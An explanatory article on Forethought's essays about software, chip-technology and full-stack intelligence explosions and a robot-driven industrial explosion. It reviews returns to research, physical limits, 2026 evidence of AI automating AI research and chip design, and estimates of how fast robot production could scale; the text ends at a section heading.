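# Forethought's "Three Types of Intelligence Explosion" and "The Industrial Explosion"

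## The three feedback loops and the order in which AI would take them over

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, large rise in AI capabilities that follows once AI systems do the work of improving AI. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity, and called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, he argued, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

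Good's argument concerns design, but AI systems also run on chips, which have to be made in factories with specialised equipment. In 2025 the research group Forethought published two linked essays that include this physical side. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, appeared on 17 March and separates AI progress into feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production. *The Industrial Explosion*, by Davidson and Hadshar, followed on 21 May and covers robots and factories that build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar call it a "rough research note" and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. The March essay has no such label, but its summary tables mark the main estimates as "very rough".

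The March essay measures progress in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. This puts better algorithms, faster chips and larger stocks of chips on the same scale. A lab that doubles its stock of chips and finds a training method that needs half as many operations for the same result quadruples its effective compute. The quantities soon become so large that the essay counts in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Forethought cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that effective compute has lately grown by about one order of magnitude a year.

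### One lap around each loop

A feedback loop here is a cycle in which better AI improves an input to AI development, which leads to even better AI.

The first feedback loop is in software, which includes training algorithms, AI-generated training data, ways of using more computation while a model is answering, and post-training enhancements (improvements such as fine-tuning, made after a model's main training). In the central case, AI systems do all the research and engineering at a leading AI lab. They find a more efficient algorithm, the lab uses it to train a new model on the chips it already owns, and the new model, being a better researcher, finds the next algorithm. The main delay is training, which takes about three months for a new state-of-the-art model, though some post-training enhancements take only days.

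In the chip technology loop, AI improves the quality of chips by doing the cognitive work of the research departments at companies such as NVIDIA, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print circuits onto silicon. The same number of factories then produces chips that perform more operations per second. AI developers use these chips to train and run more capable models, which are then used for further semiconductor research. This loop takes longer because manufacturers need months to fit a new technology into their plants and many more to produce a useful stock of the new chips.

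The chip production loop increases the number of chips. Robots mine and transport the raw materials, build the fabs (factories that make computer chips) and operate them. The additional chips train and run more and better AI systems. These systems design better robots, which build more fabs, though each new fab takes years to build.

These time lags limit how sudden an intelligence explosion could be. In the two years it might take to build a fab, a lab could train eight generations of models in sequence, each drawing on the discoveries of the last. A sufficiently capable AI might also shorten the lags by finding quicker ways to train models or build factories. Forethought expects anyone who wants fast AI progress to start with post-training enhancements, then train new models, then design chips that don't require refitting a fab, moving on to slower improvements as the quicker ones run out.

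### Why software comes first, and why there are three types

Forethought also ranks the loops by how soon AI could take over the work. This is a separate question from the length of the lags, but the order is the same. Software research would come first because it is entirely virtual. AI labs can generate the data they need to automate it, they have direct access to their own workflows, and the short lag gives them a reason to start there.

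"Three Types of Intelligence Explosion" also classes chip research as virtual, but it lists several obstacles to automating it. Much of the knowledge is held by individual specialists who pass it from master to apprentice and don't work at AI labs, so training data are hard to get. The tasks are more varied than those in software. Hardware experiments have to happen in the physical world, which makes it difficult to give an AI system automatic feedback on its performance. Chip production comes last because it involves cognitive and physical tasks along the whole supply chain, including mining, and because robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to progress.

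Three loops could in principle combine in seven ways: each alone, any two together, or all three. The authors reduce the seven to three by adding one assumption to the sequence, namely that a loop keeps running when the next one joins it. An explosion driven by chip production alone then drops out, because AI would already be doing the software research by the time robots could build fabs. The remaining types are these:

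- A software intelligence explosion runs on AI-made software improvements alone, using existing chips.
- An AI-technology intelligence explosion needs AI-driven improvement in both software and chip technology, but no automated chip production.
- A full-stack intelligence explosion needs AI-driven improvement in software, chip technology and chip production together.

The sequence would hold even if AI mastered software and chip research on the same day, because the software loop would complete several rounds before the first improved chips were made. A software explosion, if one is possible, would be well under way by then. AI progress speeds up only if each round of improvement makes the next one come faster, and Forethought puts the chance of that at about 50% for software alone, 75% with chip technology added, and 90% for the full stack. All three types could occur in turn, or only one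 or two, or none. Forethought distinguishes the three types largely because it considers the AI-technology and full-stack types under-analysed.

### Is three the right number?

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill concede in an appendix that their choice of three loops is "natural but somewhat arbitrary", since each could be divided further. Within software, one could separate post-training from the main training run. One could also separate out algorithms that researchers must adapt to new hardware and data that only physical experiments can supply, both of which involve much longer delays. Within chip technology, a fab can often start printing a new NVIDIA design straight away, but an advance at ASML requires building and installing new lithography machines first. Advances in basic materials science take even longer to reach chips. In chip production, automating the final assembly of a fab is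 a far smaller job than automating the machines that make the machines that make the lithography equipment.

If every loop contains slow parts, those parts may set its pace, and the lags of three months or many months may be too short. Forethought replies that AI would take over the quickest components first, and that the resulting progress would help shorten the longer delays. It adds that the slow components are in many cases a small part of what drives progress. New models and post-training enhancements matter more to software than physical data collection does, and chip design and ASML's research matter more to chips than materials science does.

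The second reply works for research, where a lab that cannot improve one thing can usually improve another. It is less convincing for production, and the paper gives no example from that loop. A fab without lithography machines cannot make advanced chips, even if robots can build the fab itself quickly. The argument for the chip production loop therefore depends on the first reply, that earlier progress in AI will have shortened the delays by the time they start to limit progress.

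### Why physical growth would start later

Robots that could mine, build and operate machinery for chip fabs could do the same for other industries. Davidson and Hadshar use the term "industrial explosion" for rapid growth of physical production across industries once machines can build more machines without human labour. They expect it to begin after the intelligence explosion and to move more slowly at first.

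The later start is due to the physical work involved. Physical tasks are more varied than cognitive ones, especially those in a narrow field such as AI research. Office work produces documents, meeting notes and potentially screen recordings that AI systems can learn from, while data on physical work are scarce and expensive to collect. Virtual tasks also avoid many of the practical difficulties of working in the real world. AI systems could direct human workers sooner, because that doesn't require advanced robots.

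To explain the slower pace, Forethought compares rates of improvement. AI chips double in computing power per dollar about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. Forethought guesses that robot technology takes one to four years to double. That range includes the figure for chips, so comparing robots with chips alone is not decisive. Together, however, the two AI trends produce a doubling about every eight months, which is faster than even the optimistic guess of one year for robots.

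A stronger reason is that AI models can be copied much faster than robots can be built. Once a lab has trained a powerful model, it can run millions of copies in parallel. An engineer who perfected a humanoid robot would have one robot and a design, and manufacturers would need years to produce millions. Building a complex new factory also takes longer than training a new AI model, which adds to the delay. A first estimate of how long the stock of robots might then take to double is on the order of a year.

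### How far AI had taken over by late 2026

Eighteen months after the essays appeared, the software feedback loop was running, with people still involved. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes tracking the share of AI research and development that AI performs. Anthropic's model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August. Campbell (2026) also reported this figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

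Anthropic rated AI's involvement on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works without any human involvement. AI "leads" when a person gives a high-level instruction and supervises while the AI does most of the work. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how the company arrived at the 26% figure. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, chat messages and other documents for July and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the levels. In February, Claude had led less than 1% of the work. By August, AI was at least collaborating on more than 90% of the work, but it did none of it fully autonomously.

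That is a steep rise for six months, but it measures who does the work, and AI progress need not speed up in proportion. If AI did nine tenths of a project instantly and people did the remaining tenth at their old pace, the project would still take a tenth as long as before. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its researchers now contribute code faster and run more experiments, but the company does not expect overall progress to keep up with those measures, because research has many potential bottlenecks. People there still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether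 to scale up a system.

Claude was also furthest behind in this kind of judgement. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of choosing what to try next at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, says of AI that designs its own successor without human help: "We are not there yet".

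AI had taken over less of the work in chip technology, but it had helped improve the hardware it runs on. On 18 November 2026 OpenAI described how its models had improved circuits in Jalapeño, its first custom chip for running AI models. The figures come from *AI开始优化芯片“大脑* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. OpenAI began using GPT-4o on the design in early 2025. The models reworked the circuits that add and multiply numbers, and one new multiplier took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. Together the changes cut the area of standard cells, the basic building blocks of a circuit, by about 13% in the chip's vector unit and 10% in its matrix unit, and engineers confirmed the improvements in the finished silicon. *‘This is how AI should be used’* (Roach, 2026) reports that OpenAI halved the usual development time for such a chip.

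OpenAI's models have also worked on hardware at the chip designer AMD. They rewrote the code that describes key blocks of its flagship graphics processor, which engineers had already optimised heavily, and improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14%. Ferreira (2026), in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, reports that this completed a year's worth of development in under five months. AMD has used some of the changes in chip designs it recently sent for manufacture, as 凤凰网 notes, and has saved others for later versions.

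These results fit the predicted order, with software ahead, but they weaken one of the reasons for it. Davidson and colleagues expected chip research to be harder to automate because the knowledge lies outside AI labs and the feedback comes from physical experiments. OpenAI got around the first obstacle by designing its own chip and then working with AMD. The second hardly arises in circuit design, where engineers write code and other software can calculate the circuit's area and speed before anyone makes the chip. This makes circuit design more like the software loop than like ASML's work on lithography machines, where new equipment has to be built before anyone can test it. Even so, one pass through the chip loop still took a long time. For Jalapeño, it was about a year and a half from GPT-4o's first contributions in early 2025 to OpenAI's account of the chip's development in August 2026.

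## Whether each feedback loop speeds up, and how far it can run

A feedback loop can keep running without progress getting any faster. When AI first takes over a field of research, progress jumps because there are suddenly many more researchers. It may then slow down, because researchers make the easiest discoveries first. Whether it does depends on the returns to research, r, the number of times output doubles when the research input doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last. If r is 1, progress continues at a steady exponential rate, and if r is below 1, progress slows.

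Forethought states this condition without a worked example, so here is one. Suppose a lab has a fixed stock of chips and AI does all of its research. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the lab can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one, but twice as many researchers share the work, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long.

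If r is 1.2, that factor is 0.89. A lab whose first doubling took 4.5 months would need 4.0 months for the second, 3.6 for the third and 1.6 for the tenth. If r is 0.4, the factor is 2.8, and the same lab would need more than a year for the second doubling, three years for the third and eight and a half for the fourth. Both values come from an estimate for AI software that Davidson and Tom Houlden published in 2025, with a central figure of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

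### The evidence for each loop

The width of that range helps explain why Forethought gives software alone only an even chance of speeding up. The essay also cites Epoch AI's estimates for several areas of AI, which run from 0.8 to 3.5.

Later estimates are somewhat higher. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Only one of the three 90% intervals lies entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each area, which is a rough proxy. Davidson is one of the 2026 paper's many authors, so that paper is not fully independent of the Forethought essays.

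Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at these levels and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half of full automation. The calculation averages the estimates for the three areas, which implies that doubling the number of researchers makes discoveries come about 2.6 times as fast. That is hard to believe because, as the paper points out, researchers working at the same time often duplicate each other's efforts. If doubling the number of researchers only doubled the rate of discovery and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take nearly two years.

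For chip technology, the historical record looks much stronger. Each doubling of spending on hardware research has produced about five doublings in computing power per dollar. This figure needs to come down because it covers all the inputs to research, including equipment, while AI would supply only the thinking, and because chips are now closer to their physical limits. Forethought still puts the probability of getting more than one doubling of output per doubling of input at about 65%. That is modest given a starting estimate of five, so Forethought must think the two corrections could be very large.

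The argument that the chip production loop will speed up rests mostly on logic. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so r starts at 1, which alone gives only steady exponential growth. If the robots also improve robot technology at all, r rises above 1 and growth speeds up. If raw materials become harder to extract, r falls, although in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity. Forethought gives this loop an 80% chance of speeding up on its own, an estimate that depends on innovation continuing to outweigh scarcity.

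Forethought gives a 75% chance that software and chip technology together speed up, and a 90% chance for all three loops combined. Both figures are lower than they would be if the loops were independent. Software has a 50% chance alone and chip technology 65%, so if they were independent, at least one would speed up by itself in 82.5% of cases, and the two together might also succeed where neither could alone. Forethought must therefore be treating the loops as correlated. This is reasonable, because software and chip technology both depend on how much extra thinking helps when experiments and equipment are limited. All the percentages set aside regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, so the overall chance of acceleration is lower.

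### How much room there is

No loop can speed up forever, because r has to fall below 1 as technology approaches its physical limits. Distant limits allow more progress in total, and they also leave more time for progress to accelerate, so its top speed would be higher. Forethought estimates the room available to each loop as follows:

| Loop | Chance of speeding up alone | Room, in orders of magnitude | Room including earlier loops |
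|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 50% | 12 | 12 |
| Chip technology | 65% | 6 | 18 |
| Chip production, using energy captured on Earth | 80% | 5 | 23 |

The software figure comes from a comparison with the human brain. Forethought supposes that training the first AI to match top human experts will take about 10^29 operations. A person learns with the equivalent of about 10^24, so the AI would be five orders of magnitude less efficient. Forethought guesses that software could go on to become seven orders of magnitude more efficient than the brain, for a total gain of 12. (The essay's summary says 13, but its main text and tables say 12.) The estimate covers only training efficiency, not other kinds of software progress.

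Chips could improve by about two orders of magnitude within the current technology, and by six in total if they approach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that an ordinary computation must use each time it erases a bit of information. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might go further. Energy limits chip production. Energy captured on Earth would allow about five orders of magnitude more chips, and capturing the sun's whole output from space would add another nine, which is consistent with only about one part in two billion of the sun's light reaching Earth. The total across the three loops would then be 32 orders of magnitude.

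Forethought translates these numbers into capabilities using the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 as a unit. If the past relationship between effective compute and capabilities holds, improvements in software could produce about four such jumps, chip technology two more, and chip production another two to five. At the recent pace of one order of magnitude a year, software improvements would take 12 years to reach their limit. At the essay's theoretical top speed, with effective compute doubling every day or so, they would take about 40 days.

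Some of that room for software improvement may already be gone. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), reports that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. That is less than a thousandth of the 10^29 that Forethought assumed for expert-level AI. If the first expert-level system needs only about 10^26, it will be two orders of magnitude less efficient than a human learner. Software would then have about nine orders of magnitude of room left instead of 12, because AI would have reached expert level closer to the same limit.

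Forethought sketches three ways in which these speeds and limits could combine:

- In the gradual scenario, software and chip technology are too weak to produce acceleration. A full-stack explosion begins at about the pace of AI progress in 2020–2024, because fabs take so long to build, and eventually reaches doubling times of months or less.
- In the bumpy scenario, software takes off quickly but slows down after about three orders of magnitude. The other loops start rather slowly some time later and then become extremely fast.
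- In the rapid scenario, software gains six orders of magnitude or more within months. The resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips and building fabs, so the later explosions are already under way before the first one noticeably slows.

"Three Types of Intelligence Explosion" points out that people have given little strategic thought to the gradual and bumpy scenarios, in which AI becomes far superhuman only after long delays and a large industrial expansion. The bumpy scenario would use only a quarter of the estimated room for software improvement, so r would have to fall below 1 long before software reaches its physical limit. The most obvious possible cause is a shortage of chips.

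### Whether a shortage of chips would stop the software loop

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to train the final model. Epoch AI estimates that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. Full automation would greatly increase the number of researchers without adding any chips. OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens (fragments of text) a day, and an AI agent uses about 500,000 for a day's research. From these figures, Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run about 20 million automated researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Most of them would be waiting to run experiments, and the chips running the researchers could not run experiments at the same time.

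Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined this objection in 2025. The limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not solve the problem by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same factor.

The reply is that labs may not need to test everything at full scale. Researchers can already predict the results of some large training runs from very small ones, and AI researchers could find better ways to do it. But some improvements are hard to see in small experiments. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones. The estimates of r may therefore be too high for a fixed stock of chips. They come from years when labs were adding chips rapidly, and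 some of what was counted as software progress may have needed those extra chips. Other errors lower the estimates. Most leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and a simple count of researchers doesn't account for the possibility that one brilliant researcher can do what a thousand mediocre ones cannot.

Kaplan offers some evidence for each side. He writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities, which suggests that labs can build much better models without much larger training runs. He also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true if better algorithms reduce the compute needed for the final training run but take many experiments to discover. The shortage of chips for experiments therefore remains the more serious version of the objection. It applies mainly to the software loop on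 its own, since the two chip loops would eventually supply more and better chips.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

In the worked example with r at 1.2, efficiency doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 41 months. A graph of efficiency would approach a vertical line at that point. Nobody expects efficiency to become infinite, but many models of an intelligence explosion have this shape.

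Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth to infinity in a finite time depends on treating progress as continuous. In reality, a lab has to finish one improvement before the next can build on it. If each round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, only a limited number of rounds fit into any period. Each adds a finite amount, so capabilities cannot become infinite in that period, however large the additions are. That would require the time per round to shrink quickly towards zero.

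Ord illustrates this with a model that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985, in which AI does the research that makes computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the AI then works twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit within four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, roughly the time it takes to train a new model today, then from the fourth doubling on, each would take three months. The growth rate would be extremely high but would stop rising.

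Even if rounds stop getting shorter, progress can still be faster than exponential as long as each round brings a larger proportional gain than the last. Ord thinks it plausible that each round would instead improve AI by about the same factor. Progress would then accelerate as AI replaced slow human work, settle at a fast exponential rate once the rounds could not get shorter, and eventually level off. Even a constant speed-up could be dangerous, because at ten times the human pace, a decade of progress would arrive every year.

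The value of r is still a useful test of whether progress is accelerating at a given moment, but a value above 1 does not show how long the acceleration will last. Forethought does not rely on infinite growth either. It expects training time for new models to limit the speed of software progress once the quick post-training improvements run out. Ord's result matters most for the rapid scenario, which depends on AI greatly shortening the delays in making chips and building fabs. Ord expects each kind of delay to have a minimum, but nobody has yet measured those minimums.

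### How close AI research was to the threshold in 2026

Forethought's test applies once AI does all the research, but in 2026 people still did part of it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) adapt the test to this situation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask whether AI progress could accelerate without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers and training compute.

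They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks. Based on past data, doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points. They assume an r of 1, so progress sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain doubles the amount of effective research, which means about 15% more research productivity per point. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research about 15% more productive.

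The observed gain averaged about 9% per point, compounding to a fourfold gain over the 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the benefit, but they also expect the gain per point to have risen as models improved, so the average may understate the latest gain.

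The conclusion that AI was below the threshold depends on the value assumed for r. The value of 1 comes from taking both algorithmic efficiency and research effort to have tripled each year. Another estimate listed in the same source has efficiency growing tenfold a year. If research effort still tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the observed 9%. But research effort has probably also more than tripled each year, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

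Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence on three of four measures that capabilities have accelerated, and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham examined figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The figures measure how badly each model predicts the text of files from OpenAI's own codebase after the first stage of training. Since early 2026 this error has been falling about seven times faster than it did from 2022 to 2025.

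This fits the start of a software intelligence explosion, but it also fits a single jump as AI takes over more of the work, or larger training budgets. People developed reasoning models, a new method, before AI did much of the research, so the acceleration from these models is weak evidence that AI was already speeding up its own development.

### Links to the wider economy

Better AI also earns money, which AI companies can spend on more chips and data. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek, includes this economic loop in a mathematical model that links software and hardware research to economic output. In models of this kind, the strengths of the loops add up, so several loops that are each too weak to produce acceleration alone can produce it together. This supports Forethought's view that an AI-technology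 or full-stack explosion could happen even if a software explosion cannot. Chan and colleagues report that the model also shows that sufficiently fast automation of software and hardware research could in principle set off an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate. The model gives the conditions for this, but there are few data on which tasks would remain hard to automate or how much they would slow progress.

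Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, object to the concept of an intelligence explosion. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, they compared using the term to calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion. Engines did become much more powerful, but growth also depended on changes in agriculture, transport, finance and law. They argued that focusing on AI research overstates the role of intelligence and neglects the many other changes an economy needs before it can grow much faster. Early evidence is consistent with this view. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

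The objection is weaker against a full-stack explosion, which already involves mining, construction, energy and manufacturing. A software explosion could also happen without broad economic change, because it only requires AI to get better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues think this kind of narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, particularly in work where a computer can quickly check the result, such as programming and mathematics. In that case, Besiroglu and Erdil could be right about the economy even if AI research accelerated, and effective compute would not reliably show how much AI could do in other kinds of work.

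## How fast robots and factories could multiply

Today a new factory is only useful if there are people to work in it. An industrial explosion would eventually remove that limit. Forethought expects the explosion to happen in three stages: AI-directed human labour, fully autonomous robot factories, and nanotechnology.

### From AI-directed workers to self-reproducing factories

In the first stage, workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI systems use the data to advise them as they work, improve processes across whole factories and coordinate large projects. Forethought estimates the increase in physical output by multiplying three factors:

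- Individual workers might become about twice as productive. Studies within firms suggest that a worker three standard deviations above the mean produces 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average worker.
- Better planning and organisation might make firms three times as productive. A firm two standard deviations above the mean is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm.
- The number of manual workers might double as people leave office jobs that AI has taken over.

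Multiplying these gives 12, which Forethought rounds to about 10. Even 10 looks generous. The first two factors overlap, because a firm with better workers also counts as a more productive firm. Manual workers far outnumber office workers worldwide, so the third factor is plausible only in richer countries. Workers also need machines, so a car plant with one paint shop may not double its output by doubling its workforce, even if the workers are well directed.

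In the second stage, robots and other machines replace human workers completely. A whole network of mines and factories reproduces itself, with machines making parts for other machines, so no single robot has to be able to copy itself. Many early robots would probably be humanoid because existing equipment suits human bodies, but later designs wouldn't have to be. The feedback loop begins at this stage because production no longer depends on the number of people.

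The third stage begins when engineers can't make ordinary machines reproduce any faster. Smaller things, such as bacteria, can reproduce more quickly, partly because they have more surface area relative to their volume for absorbing material. Nanotechnology would extend this to the atomic scale, with tiny machines assembling a wide range of structures.

### Two estimates of the first doubling

Forethought estimates in two ways how long the first self-reproducing robots would take to double in number, given today's physical technology and plenty of AI to direct them.

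The first estimate uses US manufacturing, which has about $5.4 trillion of capital and adds about $2.6 trillion of value a year. If all of that value went into new capital, matching the existing stock would take 5.4 ÷ 2.6, or about two years. The new factories would start producing before the two years were up, which would cut the doubling time to about 17 months. But some of the output would have to replace worn-out equipment, and the robots would add to the capital needed.

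The second estimate starts with a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. The doubling time is longer than that because robots also need factories and tools, which have to double too.

Forethought expects the actual doubling time to be towards the short end of its range. Human workers would help at first, and manufacturers could convert existing plants before they had to build new ones. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have also doubled about every two years when demand was high. By comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

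The essay gives the US manufacturing figures in billions instead of trillions and writes both fractions upside down, which would give 0.48 and 2.4 instead of two years and five months. More importantly, the main text puts the first doubling at about a year, while the appendix concludes that it would take "a few years". Forethought's later calculations use one year. If the first doubling took three years instead, every later doubling would also take three times as long.

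### A check against the whole economy

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, made a much more detailed estimate in a 2026 series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. It combines US government tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others with data on how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly that equipment wears out. Binder uses these to calculate the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output and keeps its production methods unchanged.

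With only one industry, the calculation would be simple. If $100 of machines could make $60 of new machines a year after covering materials and wear, the stock would grow at a rate of 0.6 a year and double in about 14 months. With many industries, the condition is:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists each industry's output. Ax is what the industries use up in production, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gKx is the new equipment that lets every industry grow at rate g. Only one mix of industries can sustain the maximum rate. In that mix, machinery would make up about 17% of output, compared with 1% in the US today, and construction about 20%, compared with 5%.

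Binder adds the complications one at a time. "Emergency use" means that factories run day and night, with realistic stops for maintenance.

| Assumptions, added in turn | Growth rate per year, current use | Doubling time | Growth rate per year, emergency use | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.61 | 14 months | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computing have to be built | 0.56 | 15 months | 0.79 | 11 months |
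| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 0.51 | 16 months | 0.70 | 12 months |
| New equipment and buildings take time to start work | 0.45 | 18 months | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 36 months | 0.32 | 26 months |

This supports Forethought's figure of about a year with different data and a different method, although Davidson commented on drafts of the series. It also supports the doubts about a tenfold gain from AI-directed workers. With free labour, running every plant every hour of the week would raise the growth rate from 0.61 to 1.38, so existing equipment could not produce close to ten times as much.

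These rates apply only once the economy has the right mix of industries, so a one-year doubling time doesn't mean that the economy would double in the first year. The US makes too few machine tools and too many consumer goods to start at that rate. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double after full automation, and about two more to double again. With realistic construction delays and savings, the first doubling would take four to five years. Electricity generation would be slow to double because it is already a large industry and new power plants need a lot of capital.

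Better use of existing methods could increase the maximum growth rate. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder leaves out the offices and services that exist only for human staff, and allows cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. Building a machine to last 30 years is wasteful when the economy doubles every year, because the machine will be a negligible part of the economy for nearly all of that time. Older methods also become attractive when robots make labour cheap. A steel mill from 1947, for example, used more workers and less machinery than a modern one. Together these changes give a doubling time of four to eight months without any new technology, though Binder is less sure of some of them than of the basic calculation.

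### Whether full automation is likely

Vasco Grilo raised a more basic objection in September 2026, when reposting *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a Forethought podcast interview with Binder. Grilo thinks Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". This is right, because the tables show how fast an automated economy could grow, not whether anyone will manage to automate it or choose to reinvest most of its output. Binder partly agrees, writing that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be correct.

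In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and the technology writer Timothy B. Lee disagree widely about when AI systems could maintain and expand themselves without human labour. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years.

Lee's main concern is reliability. A robot that needs a new elbow motor every week is not economical, however cheap it is to make, and the estimate that a robot pays for itself in five months holds only if the robot works for at least that long. Lee cites Starship's delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels that worked well six years earlier but still weren't common. Once a humanoid robot can do what a person can, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or more that are cheap and easy to repair. Cotra replies that intelligence limits today's robots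 more than their bodies do. If so, better AI could make existing designs useful quite suddenly.

Lee also expects machines to do 95% to 99% of many jobs while people do the rest. Binder argues that this would delay growth but not prevent it. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone could move to the remaining tasks. This works only if people can move to where those tasks are and do them, and Lee points out that a mine in Chile needs someone at that mine who can do the job.

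### How quickly factories could produce the first robots

Binder's model starts with an economy in which robots can already do everything. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, looks at the period before that, when people still run the factories. Robot production has doubled about every three years on average, but industrial arms take about eight years to double, while humanoids have doubled every six months. The humanoid trend is a poor guide to the future because production is still tiny, at about 16,000 in 2025, and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

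If humanoid robots suddenly became good enough to replace most manual workers, production of established types of robot could double every 10 to 16 months. This assumes a speed-up like those in past emergencies, such as the Second World War, when annual growth in production of the most comparable goods increased by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West, although Western companies could convert a car plant in six to ten months.

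The scarcest parts would be precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A humanoid robot needs 20 to 40 of them. Even if every reducer made today went into humanoids, manufacturers could build only about 500,000 robots a year. But reducers are much easier to make than chips, and Denain and Rivière think supply could grow 10 to 30 times after a surge in demand.

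If that surge came at the end of 2027, they consider the following rates of humanoid production possible by the end of 2030:

- 1.5 to 3 million a year seems clearly achievable.
- 5 to 10 million a year is plausible if reducer supply expands aggressively and new factories open on schedule.
- More than 15 million a year would require unusually good luck.

The study also gives a range of 5 to 15 million, but this is what the supply of reducers could support after a surge in demand, not the overall forecast. All these figures leave out robots that help build more robots, which would speed up production after the first few waves.

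Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?*, which Forethought cites, gives a much higher estimate. The world's car factories make about 135 billion kilograms of cars a year. If converted factories could produce half that weight in 80-kilogram robots, they would make nearly a billion robots a year, and they might reach that rate in under five years. Comparing weights ignores the parts that car factories don't make, and Todd mentions that some other component might become the bottleneck. Denain and Rivière's work on reducers suggests that a component would limit production long before it reached a billion robots a year.

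### Chips, fuel and metals

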